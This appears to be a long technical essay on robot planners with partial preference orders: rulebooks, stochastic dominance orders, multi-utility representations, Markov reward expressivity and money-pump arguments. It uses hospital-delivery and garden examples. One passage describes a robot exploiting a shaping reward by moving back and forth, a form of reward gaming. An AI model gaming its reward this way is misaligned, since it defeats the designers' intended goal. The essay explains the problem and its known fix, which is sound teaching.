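Rahmani and colleagues start from a partly ordered list of goals rather than from rules with violation measures. For Bob's garden, the goals are:

- **p1** (best): tulips first, then another kind of flower.
- **p2:** two kinds of flower, not starting with the tulips.
- **p3** (not ranked against p2): only the tulips.
- **p4** (worst): only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

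A trace can satisfy several goals at once, so the planner compares traces by the sets of goals they satisfy. It first removes from each set any goal that ranks below another goal in the same set. Trace x is then at least as good as trace y if every goal left for x is at least as good as some goal left for y.

Under this definition, a robot can strictly prefer satisfying one of two unranked goals to satisfying both. Suppose the hospital lists "stay out of the sterile zone" and "stay out of the corridor" as unranked goals, and one trace satisfies both while another satisfies only the first. The second trace is at least as good as the first, because its only goal is also one of the first trace's goals. The reverse is false, because the first trace also satisfies "stay out of the corridor", which is not at least as good as the second trace's only goal. The robot would therefore strictly prefer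 entering only the corridor to staying out of both places. The hospital can prevent this by adding "stay out of both" as a separate goal and ranking it above the other two. Bob doesn't have this problem, because no trace satisfies two of his goals.

The planner stores the ranking in a preference automaton, which it builds in three steps:

1. Translate each goal into a finite automaton and run all the automata side by side. Each combined state records the progress on every goal.
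2. For each combined state, find the best goals satisfied by a trace that ends there. Put states with the same best goals into one group.
3. Draw an arrow from each group to every group that is better.

The automaton ranks traces instead of accepting or rejecting them, so it has no accepting states. To compare two traces, the planner checks which group each one ends in and whether arrows lead from one group to the other. For the garden, the automaton has six states in four groups, one group for each of Bob's goals.

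### Three ways to compare policies

Chance partly determines which goal Bob's robot achieves, because a bird sometimes forces it to hide and it can't pollinate in the rain. Each policy therefore gives a probability for each of the four outcomes, and the planner has to compare these distributions using only Bob's partial ranking.

Rahmani and colleagues do this by checking how likely each policy is to end in certain sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to end in every set and more likely to end in at least one. They consider three families of sets:

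- **Weak order:** for each outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good as it.
- **Weak\* order:** for each outcome, the set that remains after removing it and everything worse.
- **Strong order:** every set that includes all the outcomes better than any of its members.

The three orders agree when the ranking of outcomes is complete, but they can contradict each other when it is partial. Rahmani and colleagues show this with an abstract example whose ranking has the same shape as Bob's. In terms of the garden, policy X achieves p2 with probability 0.5, p3 with 0.3 and p4 with 0.2. Policy Y achieves p1 with probability 0.3, p2 with 0.2 and p4 with 0.5.

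| Set of outcomes | Orders that use it | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Weak, strong | 0 | 0.3 |
| p1 or p2 | All three | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p1 or p3 | All three | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| p1, p2 or p3 | Weak\*, strong | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Y dominates X under the weak order, because it has a better chance of the best outcome. X dominates Y under the weak\* order, because it has a better chance of avoiding the worst outcome. Neither dominates the other under the strong order.

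The strong order is the same as stochastic dominance, a standard comparison in economics and statistics. A policy that dominates another under this order has at least as high an expected score for any scoring of the outcomes that respects Bob's ranking. The weak order does not guarantee this. If Bob scores the outcomes 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, X has an expected score of 0.72 and Y only 0.48, although Y dominates X under the weak order. If he scores them 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, Y's expected score is 0.32 and X's is 0.08.

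A drawback of the strong order is that it leaves more policies unranked. It can also use far more sets. If n outcomes are all unranked against each other, every subset qualifies, so there are 2ⁿ sets.

### Several utilities in place of one

Rahmani and colleagues find a nondominated policy, one that no other policy dominates, by turning the partial ranking into several numerical objectives. They rely on a 2002 theorem by the economist Efe Ok, which implies that a list of utilities can represent any partial order on a finite set. In this representation, x is at least as good as y exactly when every utility on the list is at least as high for x as for y.

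The hospital's rulebook needs only two utilities, one for each complete ranking that fits it:

| Option | Sterile zone second | Corridor second |
|---|---|---|
| C (short corridor) | 3 | 2 |
| D (long corridor) | 2 | 1 |
| B (sterile zone) | 1 | 3 |
| A (wait) | 0 | 0 |

C is higher than D in both columns, and A is lowest in both. B is below C and D in one column and above them in the other, so it is incomparable with both.

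In the garden example, each set in the chosen stochastic order defines one utility, which is 1 for outcomes in the set and 0 for the rest, so its expected value is the probability of ending in the set. The weak and weak\* orders use different lists of utilities, and both lists represent Bob's ranking of outcomes exactly. But the two orders rank policies X and Y in opposite ways, so a partial ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine how to compare risks.

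The planner combines the preference automaton with the Markov decision process to form a multi-objective MDP. Each objective is to maximise the probability of ending in one of the sets. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy in this model is nondominated under the chosen stochastic order. This holds because the objectives are the same probabilities that the order compares, so a policy that dominated a Pareto-optimal one would also beat it on the objectives.

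Finding all the Pareto-optimal policies is usually infeasible. Rahmani and colleagues instead gave each objective a weight and found the policy with the highest weighted sum. They did this for 1,000 random sets of weights under each order.

The robot had enough battery for 12 steps, and the combined model had 36,649 states. As the theorem predicts, none of the sampled policies dominated another. But they behaved very differently, as these three policies for the weak order show:

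| Weights on {p1}, {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.357 | 0.432 | 0.010 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

The first policy usually pollinates two kinds of flower without starting with the tulips, and the third usually pollinates only the tulips. No weights could raise the probability of p1 above 0.25, because achieving p1 takes at least 12 steps, which leaves no time to hide from the bird or wait for the rain to stop.

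### Looking for a chance to improve

A planner can also use a partial ranking without comparing probabilities in detail. In *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kulkarni and Fu consider which outcomes the robot can achieve with probability one and look for moves that could lead to a better outcome.

For each state, the planner finds the best outcomes the robot can guarantee from there. One state improves on another if one of its best guaranteed outcomes is strictly better than one of the other's. A strategy is safe if no step can take the robot to a state that the current state improves on. The planner first removes every action that could violate this condition. It then looks for a strategy that is certain to bring an improvement or, if there is none, one that has some chance of bringing one.

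One example is a cleaning robot with a limited battery, on a grid where some cells can push it in a random direction. Its owner prefers a visit to region B or region E over a visit to region A, but does not rank B against E. From one cell, with four units of battery, the robot can't guarantee B and can't guarantee E. But if it moves west, it is certain to reach one of them. A planner that had to choose B or E as its target in advance would miss this opportunity. With two units, moving west only gives the robot a chance of reaching a cell from which it can guarantee one of the two.

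The safety condition compares each state only with the one before it, so it can miss a loss when some outcomes are not ranked against each other. Suppose the hospital's robot can guarantee C, then after one step only B, and after another only D. Neither step counts as a loss, because B is incomparable with both C and D. But over the two steps the robot's guarantee has dropped from C to D, which is strictly worse.

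### Which nondominated option to carry out

On the hospital's map, the rulebook eliminates A and D, but the robot still has to choose between B and C. Halder and colleagues point out that rulebooks can leave several incomparable solutions, so the designer needs a way to select one.

The planner could return the first nondominated option it finds. Both B and C are consistent with the rulebook, but which one it returns might depend on the order in which the map file lists the junctions. After a software update, the robot could start going through the sterile zone even though nobody at the hospital had changed their mind. Choosing at random would avoid this dependence, but staff would not know which route to expect.

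Weights give a more predictable choice. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because in the garden they give p2 and p3 the same score, which turns incomparability into a tie. They also determine where p2 and p3 fall between the best and worst outcomes. With p1 at 1 and p4 at 0, equal weights put p2 and p3 at 1/3 under the weak order, 1/2 under the strong order and 2/3 under the weak\* order.

These differences had no effect when the robot moved reliably. All three orders led to p1 with probability 0.241, p2 with 0.053, p3 with 0.699 and p4 with 0.007. Rahmani and colleagues then repeated the test with a robot that moved in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time:

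| Order | Score for p2 and p3 | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weak\* | 2/3 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The higher the score for the middle outcomes, the less often the robot achieved the best one. Bob never said how close the middle outcomes are to the best, so the planner had to make an assumption.

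Equal weights can also make the result depend on an option that nobody would choose. If the hospital adds up its two utilities, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so the robot takes C, the corridor. If D, the long corridor route, closes and the hospital renumbers the remaining options, C and B both get 3, because ranking above D had given C an extra point in both rankings and B an extra point in only one.

Designers can avoid the problem by completing the ranking before the robot starts work. Censi and colleagues describe a process in which regulators set the main priorities and developers then resolve the remaining ambiguities until they have a total order. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same published rulebook and build cars that pass a parked vehicle differently. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines rulebooks with incomparable rules, but according to Halder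 and colleagues, its planner arranges the rules in totally ordered classes and uses weights within each class.

The last option is to ask a person. Wongpiromsarn proves that if an alternative to an optimal trajectory does better on one rule, it must do worse on another rule that isn't lower in priority. This property could help to explain the choice. The hospital's software could show the manager that the corridor route takes four corridor steps to avoid one sterile step, and leave out A and D.

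Deciding how to use the manager's answer is harder. If the software uses it only once, she has to answer again for every delivery. If she chooses the corridor and the software saves this as a priority for the sterile-zone rule, the robot will also accept four hundred corridor steps to avoid one sterile step, a trade-off she was never asked about.

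## When a ranking of violations is a utility function

A weighted sum gives the hospital's robot a number to maximise, while a rulebook gives it only a partial ranking. Many other planners fall somewhere in between. It is often unclear whether such a planner "maximises a utility function", because people use the phrase for four different claims:

1. Each trace has a number, and better traces have higher numbers.
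2. Each trace has a number whose expected value is higher for better gambles. (A gamble assigns a known probability to each of several traces.)
3. Each step has a number, a Markov reward, and maximising the expected total of these numbers produces the same behaviour.
4. The software itself computes such a number and uses it to choose.

### A number for each trace

If a ranking of finitely many traces is complete and transitive, each trace can be given a number so that the numbers match the ranking. One such number is how many other traces it beats. When the hospital ranks delivery first, the sterile zone second and the corridor third, the short corridor route (C) beats three others, the long one (D) beats two, the sterile route (B) beats one and waiting (A) beats none. Debreu's result about strict priority shows that such numbers may not exist when there are infinitely many traces.

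The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 describe only the order. Replacing 3 with 1,000 gives the same ranking, so the size of the gap between C and D means nothing.

The hospital's rulebook, in which C is better than D and B is incomparable with both, cannot be represented by giving each of the three a single number, even if the hospital reads equal numbers as "not ranked". B and D would need the same number, because different numbers would imply a ranking between them. B and C would need the same number for the same reason. C and D would then have the same number, but C needs a higher number than D because it is better.

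### A number for each gamble

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a ranking of gambles amounts to maximising an expected value. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their theorem to the histories of an agent. The ranking has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness** and **transitivity**, which mean the same for gambles as for traces.
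- **Independence.** If X is better than Y, then X mixed with a third gamble is better than Y mixed with that gamble in the same proportion.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A ranking of gambles satisfies all four exactly when each trace can be given a utility so that the ranking orders gambles by expected utility. These utilities contain more information than an order of the traces, because the only changes to them that preserve the ranking of gambles are adding a constant to every utility and multiplying every utility by a positive number.

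Suppose the hospital uses its earlier costs of 5 for B, 8 for C and 20 for A, and the robot minimises expected cost. The robot is then indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of B and a 20 per cent chance of A, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. The order "B, then C, then A" alone would allow this indifference to occur at any chance of A between 0 and 100 per cent. A hospital that chose its costs only to put the routes in the right order might be surprised that the robot would still prefer the sterile route to the corridor if the sterile route had a 15 per cent chance of ending without a delivery, at the cost of A.

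Strict priority over probabilities violates continuity. Suppose the sterile-zone rule ranks first, a safe delivery is better than waiting, and waiting is better than entering the zone. Continuity requires some mixture of safe delivery and entry to be exactly as good as waiting, but under strict priority any chance of entry is worse than waiting.

Melvin Hausner studied preferences without continuity in 1953, as Bowling and colleagues mention. Without continuity, the utility becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. For the robot, the list is the probability of staying out of the zone and the probability of delivering. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a two-part utility of the same form from their Safety First condition.

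A fixed limit on risk can also violate independence. In the wing with the single passage, driving fast delivers with probability 0.99 and enters the sterile zone with probability 0.001. Driving slowly delivers with probability 0.90 and enters the zone with probability 0.0001. If the hospital allows a risk of at most 0.0005, driving slowly is better. If the ward cancels half of all orders before the robot sets off, the risk of driving fast falls to exactly 0.0005, which is within the limit. Driving fast is then the better policy because it delivers more often. This reversal violates independence, because the cancellations affect both policies equally.

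The same kind of rule can violate continuity. With a risk limit of 0.0001, driving slowly is only just acceptable, waiting is worse and driving fast is worst. No mixture of slow and fast driving is exactly as good as waiting, because any chance of driving fast pushes the risk over the limit. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same two failures.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, without completeness, a single utility can still agree with all of an agent's strict preferences, but it also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok avoided this in 2004 by using a set of utilities. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high for every utility in the set.

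The three stochastic orders that Rahmani and colleagues use for Bob's garden have this form, with one utility for each set of outcomes. The robot's preferences therefore violate completeness. They also violate continuity, because visiting only the tulips ranks between Bob's best and worst outcomes, but no mixture of those two is exactly as good. Any chance of the best outcome makes the mixture better than the tulips on one utility, and any chance of the worst makes it worse on another.

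### Why a single choice can always look like a weighted sum

Suppose somebody watches the robot choose one policy in one building and wants to know whether it maximises a weighted sum. If the building is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), the robot may choose at random between policies, and its choice is Pareto-optimal, the answer is always that it might. Some set of positive weights makes the chosen policy a best one:

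1. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of satisfying each rule. Random mixtures fill in the space between the points, so the result is a convex region with finitely many corners and flat sides.
2. Because the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, the region contains no point that is at least as good on every rule and better on one.
3. A straight line (or a plane, with three rules) through the chosen point can therefore separate the region from all the points that would be improvements.
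4. The slope of the line gives the weights. None of them is negative, because the improvements all lie on the far side. Because the region has flat sides, one can also tilt the line so that none of them is zero.

Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, which is easier to prove. This is why Rahmani and colleagues could use random weights to find nondominated policies.

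In the wing with the passage, each of the three policies is best for some penalty w on entering the sterile zone. Even the random policy that the robot used with a slack of 0.0005, driving fast with probability 4/9, is among the best at w = 100. Both speeds score 0.89 at that weight, so every mixture of them does too, and the weight doesn't determine the probability of 4/9.

So an observer who sees the robot drive slowly can't tell whether it uses a weight of 500, applies strict priority with a slack of 0.0001, or picks arbitrarily among nondominated policies.

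Without the flat sides, there may be no positive weights that make a given Pareto-optimal option best. In the earlier example where the robot could choose any speed from 0 to 1, waiting was Pareto-optimal, but under any positive weights, moving slowly enough scored higher.

To distinguish these planners, the observer has to compare their choices across several problems with the weights fixed. How much the observer can learn this way depends on the planner.

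An observer can't easily tell a robot with strict priority from one that gives the violation a large finite weight. Each time the first robot refuses a smaller risk, the observer has to raise the estimated weight, from 990 at a risk of one in a thousand to 990,000 at one in a million. After any finite number of observations in finite MDPs, some large weight still fits all of them.

It is easier to show that a single weight can't always explain the choices of the robot with a risk limit of 0.0005. If it has to commit to one speed, its choice to drive slowly fits only weights of at least 100. When the ward cancels half the orders, its choice to drive fast fits only weights of at most 100. If driving fast in that second case delivered with probability 0.49 instead of 0.495, the robot would make the same choice, but only weights up to about 89 would fit, so no weight would explain both choices.

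A robot that follows the rulebook can also make choices that show it isn't maximizing a utility function. The rulebook doesn't rank B against C or D, so the robot might choose B over C and D over B. But it always chooses C over D. To produce these choices, a utility function would have to rate B at least as high as C, C higher than D, and D at least as high as B, which is impossible.

### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

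Without random mixtures, even a single choice can show that a ranking is not a weighted sum. In the building with three fixed routes, the violation vectors are (0,4), (3,3) and (4,0), with sterile steps first and corridor steps second. All three are nondominated, but no positive weights give (3,3) the lowest total, as shown in the discussion of weights, so a ranking that puts (3,3) first cannot come from such a sum.

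This is consistent with the result about random policies. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the other two routes, its expected violations are (2,2), which is better than (3,3) on both counts. So (3,3) is not Pareto-optimal if the robot can randomise and the hospital cares only about expected step counts.

But no actual run of the coin toss has two steps in each zone. If an alarm sounds after four steps in either zone, the coin toss sets it off every time, and the (3,3) route never does. A hospital that wants to avoid the alarm can assign a trace utility 0 if the alarm stays silent and −1 if it sounds. Ranking by the expected value of this utility satisfies all four axioms and selects (3,3), even though the utility is not a weighted sum of step counts.

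The hospital could also score each route by its larger violation, as the Tchebycheff method does. The result then depends on whether the planner takes the maximum before or after averaging:

| | Route (0,4) | Route (3,3) | Route (4,0) | Coin toss between (0,4) and (4,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger violation on each run, then average | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average violations, then the larger one | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

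In the top row, the planner minimises an ordinary expected cost and chooses (3,3). In the bottom row, it chooses the coin toss, which violates independence. The outer routes tie at 4, so under independence any mixture of them must be as good as either, but the coin toss scores 2.

### Rewards for single steps

Most MDP planners and reinforcement learning methods assign a reward to each step instead of a utility to the whole trace. They add up these rewards, often discounting later ones. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, such as the robot's current location and action. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward.

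Bowling and colleagues show that this is easy if the reward may depend on the robot's entire history. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t can simply be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). Calculating it might require perfect memory, however. For a Markov reward, the utility must have the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount after it. They prove that this is possible exactly when the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two continuations multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t). An extra step can therefore shrink a preference or erase it, but not reverse it.

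The alarm violates this axiom. Suppose the robot can reach the ward by taking three corridor steps or by using a slower route outside the corridor. If it hasn't yet been in the corridor, the hospital prefers the three steps because they are quicker. If it has just taken one corridor step, three more would set off the alarm, so the hospital prefers the slower route. The earlier step reverses the preference, and no reward based only on locations and actions can represent that. A Markov reward can represent it if the planner adds the number of corridor steps so far to each state. A product automaton makes the same thing possible for temporal-logic rules, because its states record progress on each rule.

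In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a Markov reward can express. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that for each type, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

Another of their examples translates into a simple LTL rule. Suppose a robot passes two junctions in turn, forever. At each it can turn left to a nurses' station or right to a storeroom, and both detours take the same time. The hospital wants the robot to keep visiting both places, G F n ∧ G F m. If the robot has no memory of earlier turns, two policies are acceptable: left at junction 1 and right at junction 2, or the reverse. Its total reward has one part for the turn at each junction, so

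(left₁ + right₂) + (right₁ + left₂) = (left₁ + left₂) + (right₁ + right₂)

The two acceptable policies have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones, so no reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom and note that adding information to the state resolves it.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for whether a suitable reward exists. It solves a system of linear inequalities and returns a suitable reward if there is one. If the designer may use only a finite list of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard. They ran the polynomial-time test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable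 policies in a set differed more from one another.

A reward that works in one building may also fail in another. A task can provably have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

### One best policy or the whole ranking

Whether a Markov reward exists also depends on how much of the behaviour it must reproduce. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that a reward always exists if the task is a single policy that depends only on the current state and makes no random choices. The designer can give 1 point whenever the robot takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

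They therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. They reason that a robot in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish among the imperfect ones it might find.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a planner combines several rewards into one ranking of policies, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out rankings based on strict priority, the worst score, the number of thresholds a policy meets, or maximising one reward subject to a limit on another.

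This is consistent with the earlier argument that a large enough weight can imitate strict priority in any one finite MDP, because that argument only showed that the weight gives the right best policy. In the wing with the passage, a weight of 10,000 makes the robot wait, as strict priority does. Suppose instead that the robot drives fast on 9.99 per cent of runs and waits on the rest. Its risk is 0.0000999, slightly below the 0.0001 of always driving slowly, so strict priority ranks it higher. But it delivers on only about 10 per cent of runs, and with a weight of 10,000 it scores −0.90, while driving slowly scores −0.10. A larger weight would rank this pair correctly but would misrank another pair with an even smaller difference in risk.

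Attitudes to risk cause a related difficulty. Suppose the hospital considers eight corridor steps more than twice as bad as four and tries to express this by changing the reward for each step. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, their totals differ only by a constant and a positive factor. Changing the reward therefore can't add the extra aversion to long stays without changing the order. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that a given map rules out. A suitable reward exists on some maps, but it may not work on others.

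They also describe tasks that depend on what the robot could do as well as what it does. A hospital might require that the robot always be *able* to return to the pharmacy, whether or not it does. For any one map, a designer can list the places from which the robot can return and reward it for staying in them, but no single reward works on every map. LTL can't express this requirement either, because its formulas concern only what happens on the trace.

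### Numbers inside the software

These results don't show what the software computes. Halder and colleagues' planner encodes the levels of violation as one integer and minimises it. The preemptive method, when applied exactly, gives the same best options for the same levels without calculating a total, so one has to inspect a robot's program to find out which method it uses.

Software can also compute a number without always finding its best value. A sampling-based planner like Halder and colleagues' tries only some of the possible trajectories, so it may miss the one with the lowest integer. Its choices may then fit a different ranking from the one the number defines.

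In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. Two rewards with different numbers can represent the same preferences, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning. In their survey, they list both lexicographic and temporal-logic goals as able to express more than Markov rewards can.

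Changing a reward can change which behavior it favors. Suppose the hospital adds a small reward whenever the robot moves closer to the ward, to speed up learning. If it doesn't also subtract reward when the robot moves back, the robot may collect more reward by going back and forth. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on how to avoid this. The designer gives each state a value and rewards the robot for the change in value, so that moving back cancels the gain.

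### The planners compared

| Planner | Axiom that fails | Number for each trace | Expected utility | Markov reward | Number in the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, if states record progress on the rules | Yes |
| Strict priority, bounded counts | None, if it minimises an expected total | Yes | Only if it minimises an expected total | Yes, with weights for that building | Depends on the method |
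| Strict priority over probabilities | Continuity | Yes | No, a list compared in order | Gives the best policy in one finite MDP, not the full ranking | Usually a list |
| Limit on risk | Independence and continuity | Yes | No | May permit the best policy without singling it out | One number and a limit |
| Revision costs | None, if it minimises expected cost | Yes | Only if it minimises expected cost | Yes, if states record enough about past edits | Yes |
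| Best-effort strategies | Completeness | Yes, 1 for success and 0 for failure | No | No, because there are no probabilities | No |
| Partial order | Completeness and, usually, continuity | No, a list | No, a set of utilities | One for each utility | Only if the designer adds weights |

Bounded counts and revision costs need the conditions because they rank traces, and a ranking of traces doesn't determine a ranking of gambles. A hospital that ranks C above D above B above A can either minimise an expected total or apply strict priority to the probabilities, but only the expected total satisfies continuity. Halder and colleagues say that weights equivalent to a strict ranking are known to exist only under special assumptions, for example when the problem is linear or the rules are yes-or-no.

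The amount of information the state must record varies greatly among revision costs. Lahijanian and colleagues' planner penalizes each substitution of one event for another separately, so the penalties add up along the path. Kim and colleagues count a deletion only once, however often the robot uses it. A reward can reproduce this only if the state records which deletions the robot has already used, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each available deletion.

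Best-effort strategies violate completeness even though their goal is either met or not. In the pharmacy with a door at each end, a robot beside the left door succeeds against some visitors and a robot beside the right door succeeds against others, so neither strategy dominates the other. The hospital hasn't assigned probabilities to the visitors' behaviour, so it can't compare the strategies by expected value.

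### Does every robot maximise something?

One objection is that any robot's behaviour maximises some utility function, which could make the classification pointless. For example, a robot that circles the corridor all night maximises the function that assigns 1 to every history in which the robot does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to every other history.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts this objection, using the example of a creature that only twitches. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the objection against using utility theorems to predict how advanced AI will behave. A LessWrong forum post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, sets out the argument: all behaviour maximises some utility, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed.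 The post accepts this as technically sound but says it misses a connection between the axioms and goals.

The objection holds if the utility can depend on anything in the robot's history and has to fit only what the robot actually does. The claim is informative again once the hospital restricts the utility, for example by requiring that it depend only on the violation vector and fall whenever a violation increases. A robot that takes the long corridor route while the short one is open, or that adds needless laps of the corridor, does not maximise any such utility.

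The hospital can also require the same utility to fit the robot's choices in different buildings. The observer used this test to expose the robot with a risk limit. A utility that an observer constructs from one night's behaviour fits that night perfectly, but it doesn't predict what the robot will do in a new building.

Both restrictions depend on how the hospital describes the options. The robot with a two-step tolerance for lateness preferred route Q to P, R to Q, and P to R, so no utility function over the three routes could fit its choices. But if the description of each route includes the alternative that was open at the time, "P when R was open" and "P when Q was open" become different options and can have different utilities. This removes the cycle, so a utility function can fit the choices, but it can no longer be used to predict how the robot would choose between a pair of routes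 it has not yet faced.

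## The money-pump argument against incomparable rules

If the hospital has no good basis for ranking two rules, it can leave them unranked, but its robot may then choose a route worse than another available one. Gustafsson (2022) uses such losses in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences. Thornley (2023) disagrees in *There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay about artificial agents that led to a long debate in its comments.

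A money-pump argument describes a situation in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The conclusion of the argument is that the preferences are irrational.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The hospital with a two-step tolerance for lateness prefers route Q to P, R to Q, and P to R. Suppose it plans to use P, and a software supplier charges a small fee for each change of route. The hospital pays to change to Q, then to R, then back to P, so it ends up with its original route after paying three fees.

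If the hospital knows about all three offers, it can reason backwards. It would accept the last one, so changing to R would mean paying to return to P, which is worse than keeping Q. It therefore stops at Q and avoids the pump. Gustafsson describes a version that works even if the hospital reasons backwards. The supplier first offers to go away for a small fee. If the hospital refuses, the supplier will offer R for free, and if the hospital refuses that too, Q for free. The hospital would accept Q in place of P, so it would accept R before that, since it prefers R to Q. Refusing to pay therefore leads to R. Because the hospital prefers P to R, it pays the fee to keep P, the route it already had.

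### A pump without a trader

The pump against completeness needs no supplier, because the layout of the hospital has the same effect:

1. At junction 1, the robot can take the side door, which gives the short corridor route (C), or go on. Going on keeps the sterile route (B) open. B is not worse than C, so the robot may go on.
2. At junction 2, the robot can no longer reach C, because the passages are one-way. It can take B or the long corridor route (D). D is not worse than B, so the robot may take D.

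The robot has now spent six steps in the corridor when it could have spent four and had the same record on the other rules. Gustafsson calls an option like D a souring of C, meaning that D is the same as C except that it is worse in one respect the agent cares about.

If B and C were tied, this could not happen, because B would then be better than D and the robot would take B at junction 2.

The argument has three premises:

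- **Only open options matter.** What the robot may do at a junction depends only on what it can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- **The robot may take any option that is not strictly worse than another open one.**
- **The robot knows the whole map in advance.** Otherwise, the loss might come from ignorance and show nothing about its preferences.

Suppose a planner chooses at random among the acceptable options at each junction. It goes on half the time, and in half of those cases it takes D, so one delivery in four uses the long corridor for no benefit. A planner that compares complete routes while at the pharmacy and then sticks to its choice never takes D. But many planners, including the one by Halder and colleagues, choose again as they go.

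### Reasoning backwards from junction 2

With cyclic preferences, the hospital could predict exactly what it would do at each later offer. But at junction 1, the robot can predict only that it will take either B or D. If it knew it would take D, it would take the side door, because going on would amount to choosing D over C. If it knew it would take B, it could safely go on.

Probabilities settle some of the cases in between. Suppose the robot would take D with probability p. If it goes on, it spends an average of 1 − p steps in the sterile zone and 6p steps in the corridor, compared with 0 and 4 for C. If p is at least 2/3, going on is strictly worse than C, because it is no better on either rule and worse on at least one. If p is 1/2, the averages are 0.5 and 3, which are incomparable with C's, so the robot may go on and still end up with D.

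Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing. The robot could take the side door, or go on and take B, without acting against any preference. A trader who tried the same scheme might swap B for C and make no profit. Cyclic preferences, by contrast, leave the hospital no acceptable way to avoid paying the supplier. A loss on a quarter of deliveries is still a defect in a planner, but the hospital could fix it by changing how the software picks among acceptable options, without ranking the two rules.

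### From a permitted loss to a forced one

Gustafsson tries to close this escape route. He first argues that the robot must not go on at junction 1:

1. Going on and then taking D is irrational as a sequence, because the robot knew that C was available and better.
2. If the robot's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational.
3. The choice at junction 2 is not irrational, because D is not worse than B and C is no longer open.
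4. The choice to go on must therefore be the irrational one.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so going on is irrational even if the robot would take B.

This gives the precautionary rule that an agent must not pass up an option if doing so leads to a choice between a worse version of that option and something no better than it. Under this rule, the robot always takes C on the hospital's map.

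Precaution prevents the loss, but it also rules out B, which the hospital never ranked below C. The choice between B and C now depends on the order of the junctions. If the robot could enter the sterile zone at junction 1, and junction 2 led either to the short corridor or to a sterile zone two cells long, precaution would always send it through the sterile zone at junction 1.

Gustafsson then shows that precaution can force a loss. His Precaution Money Pump has four choices, which translate into another building with four junctions. Every route in it makes the delivery:

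| Junction | The robot can leave by | Or it can take | What precaution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor, 5 steps | The way to junction 2 | Leave, because going on might lead to 6 corridor steps |
| 2 | Corridor, 6 steps | The way to junction 3 | Nothing, because 6 corridor steps and 1 sterile step are incomparable |
| 3 | Sterile zone, 1 step | The way to junction 4 | Leave, because going on might lead to 2 sterile steps |
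| 4 | Corridor, 4 steps | Sterile zone, 2 steps | Nothing, because the two are incomparable |

The robot works from the bottom of the table to the top. This time it has no acceptable alternative to leaving at junction 1 and spending five steps in the corridor, even though it could reach the four-step corridor at junction 4.

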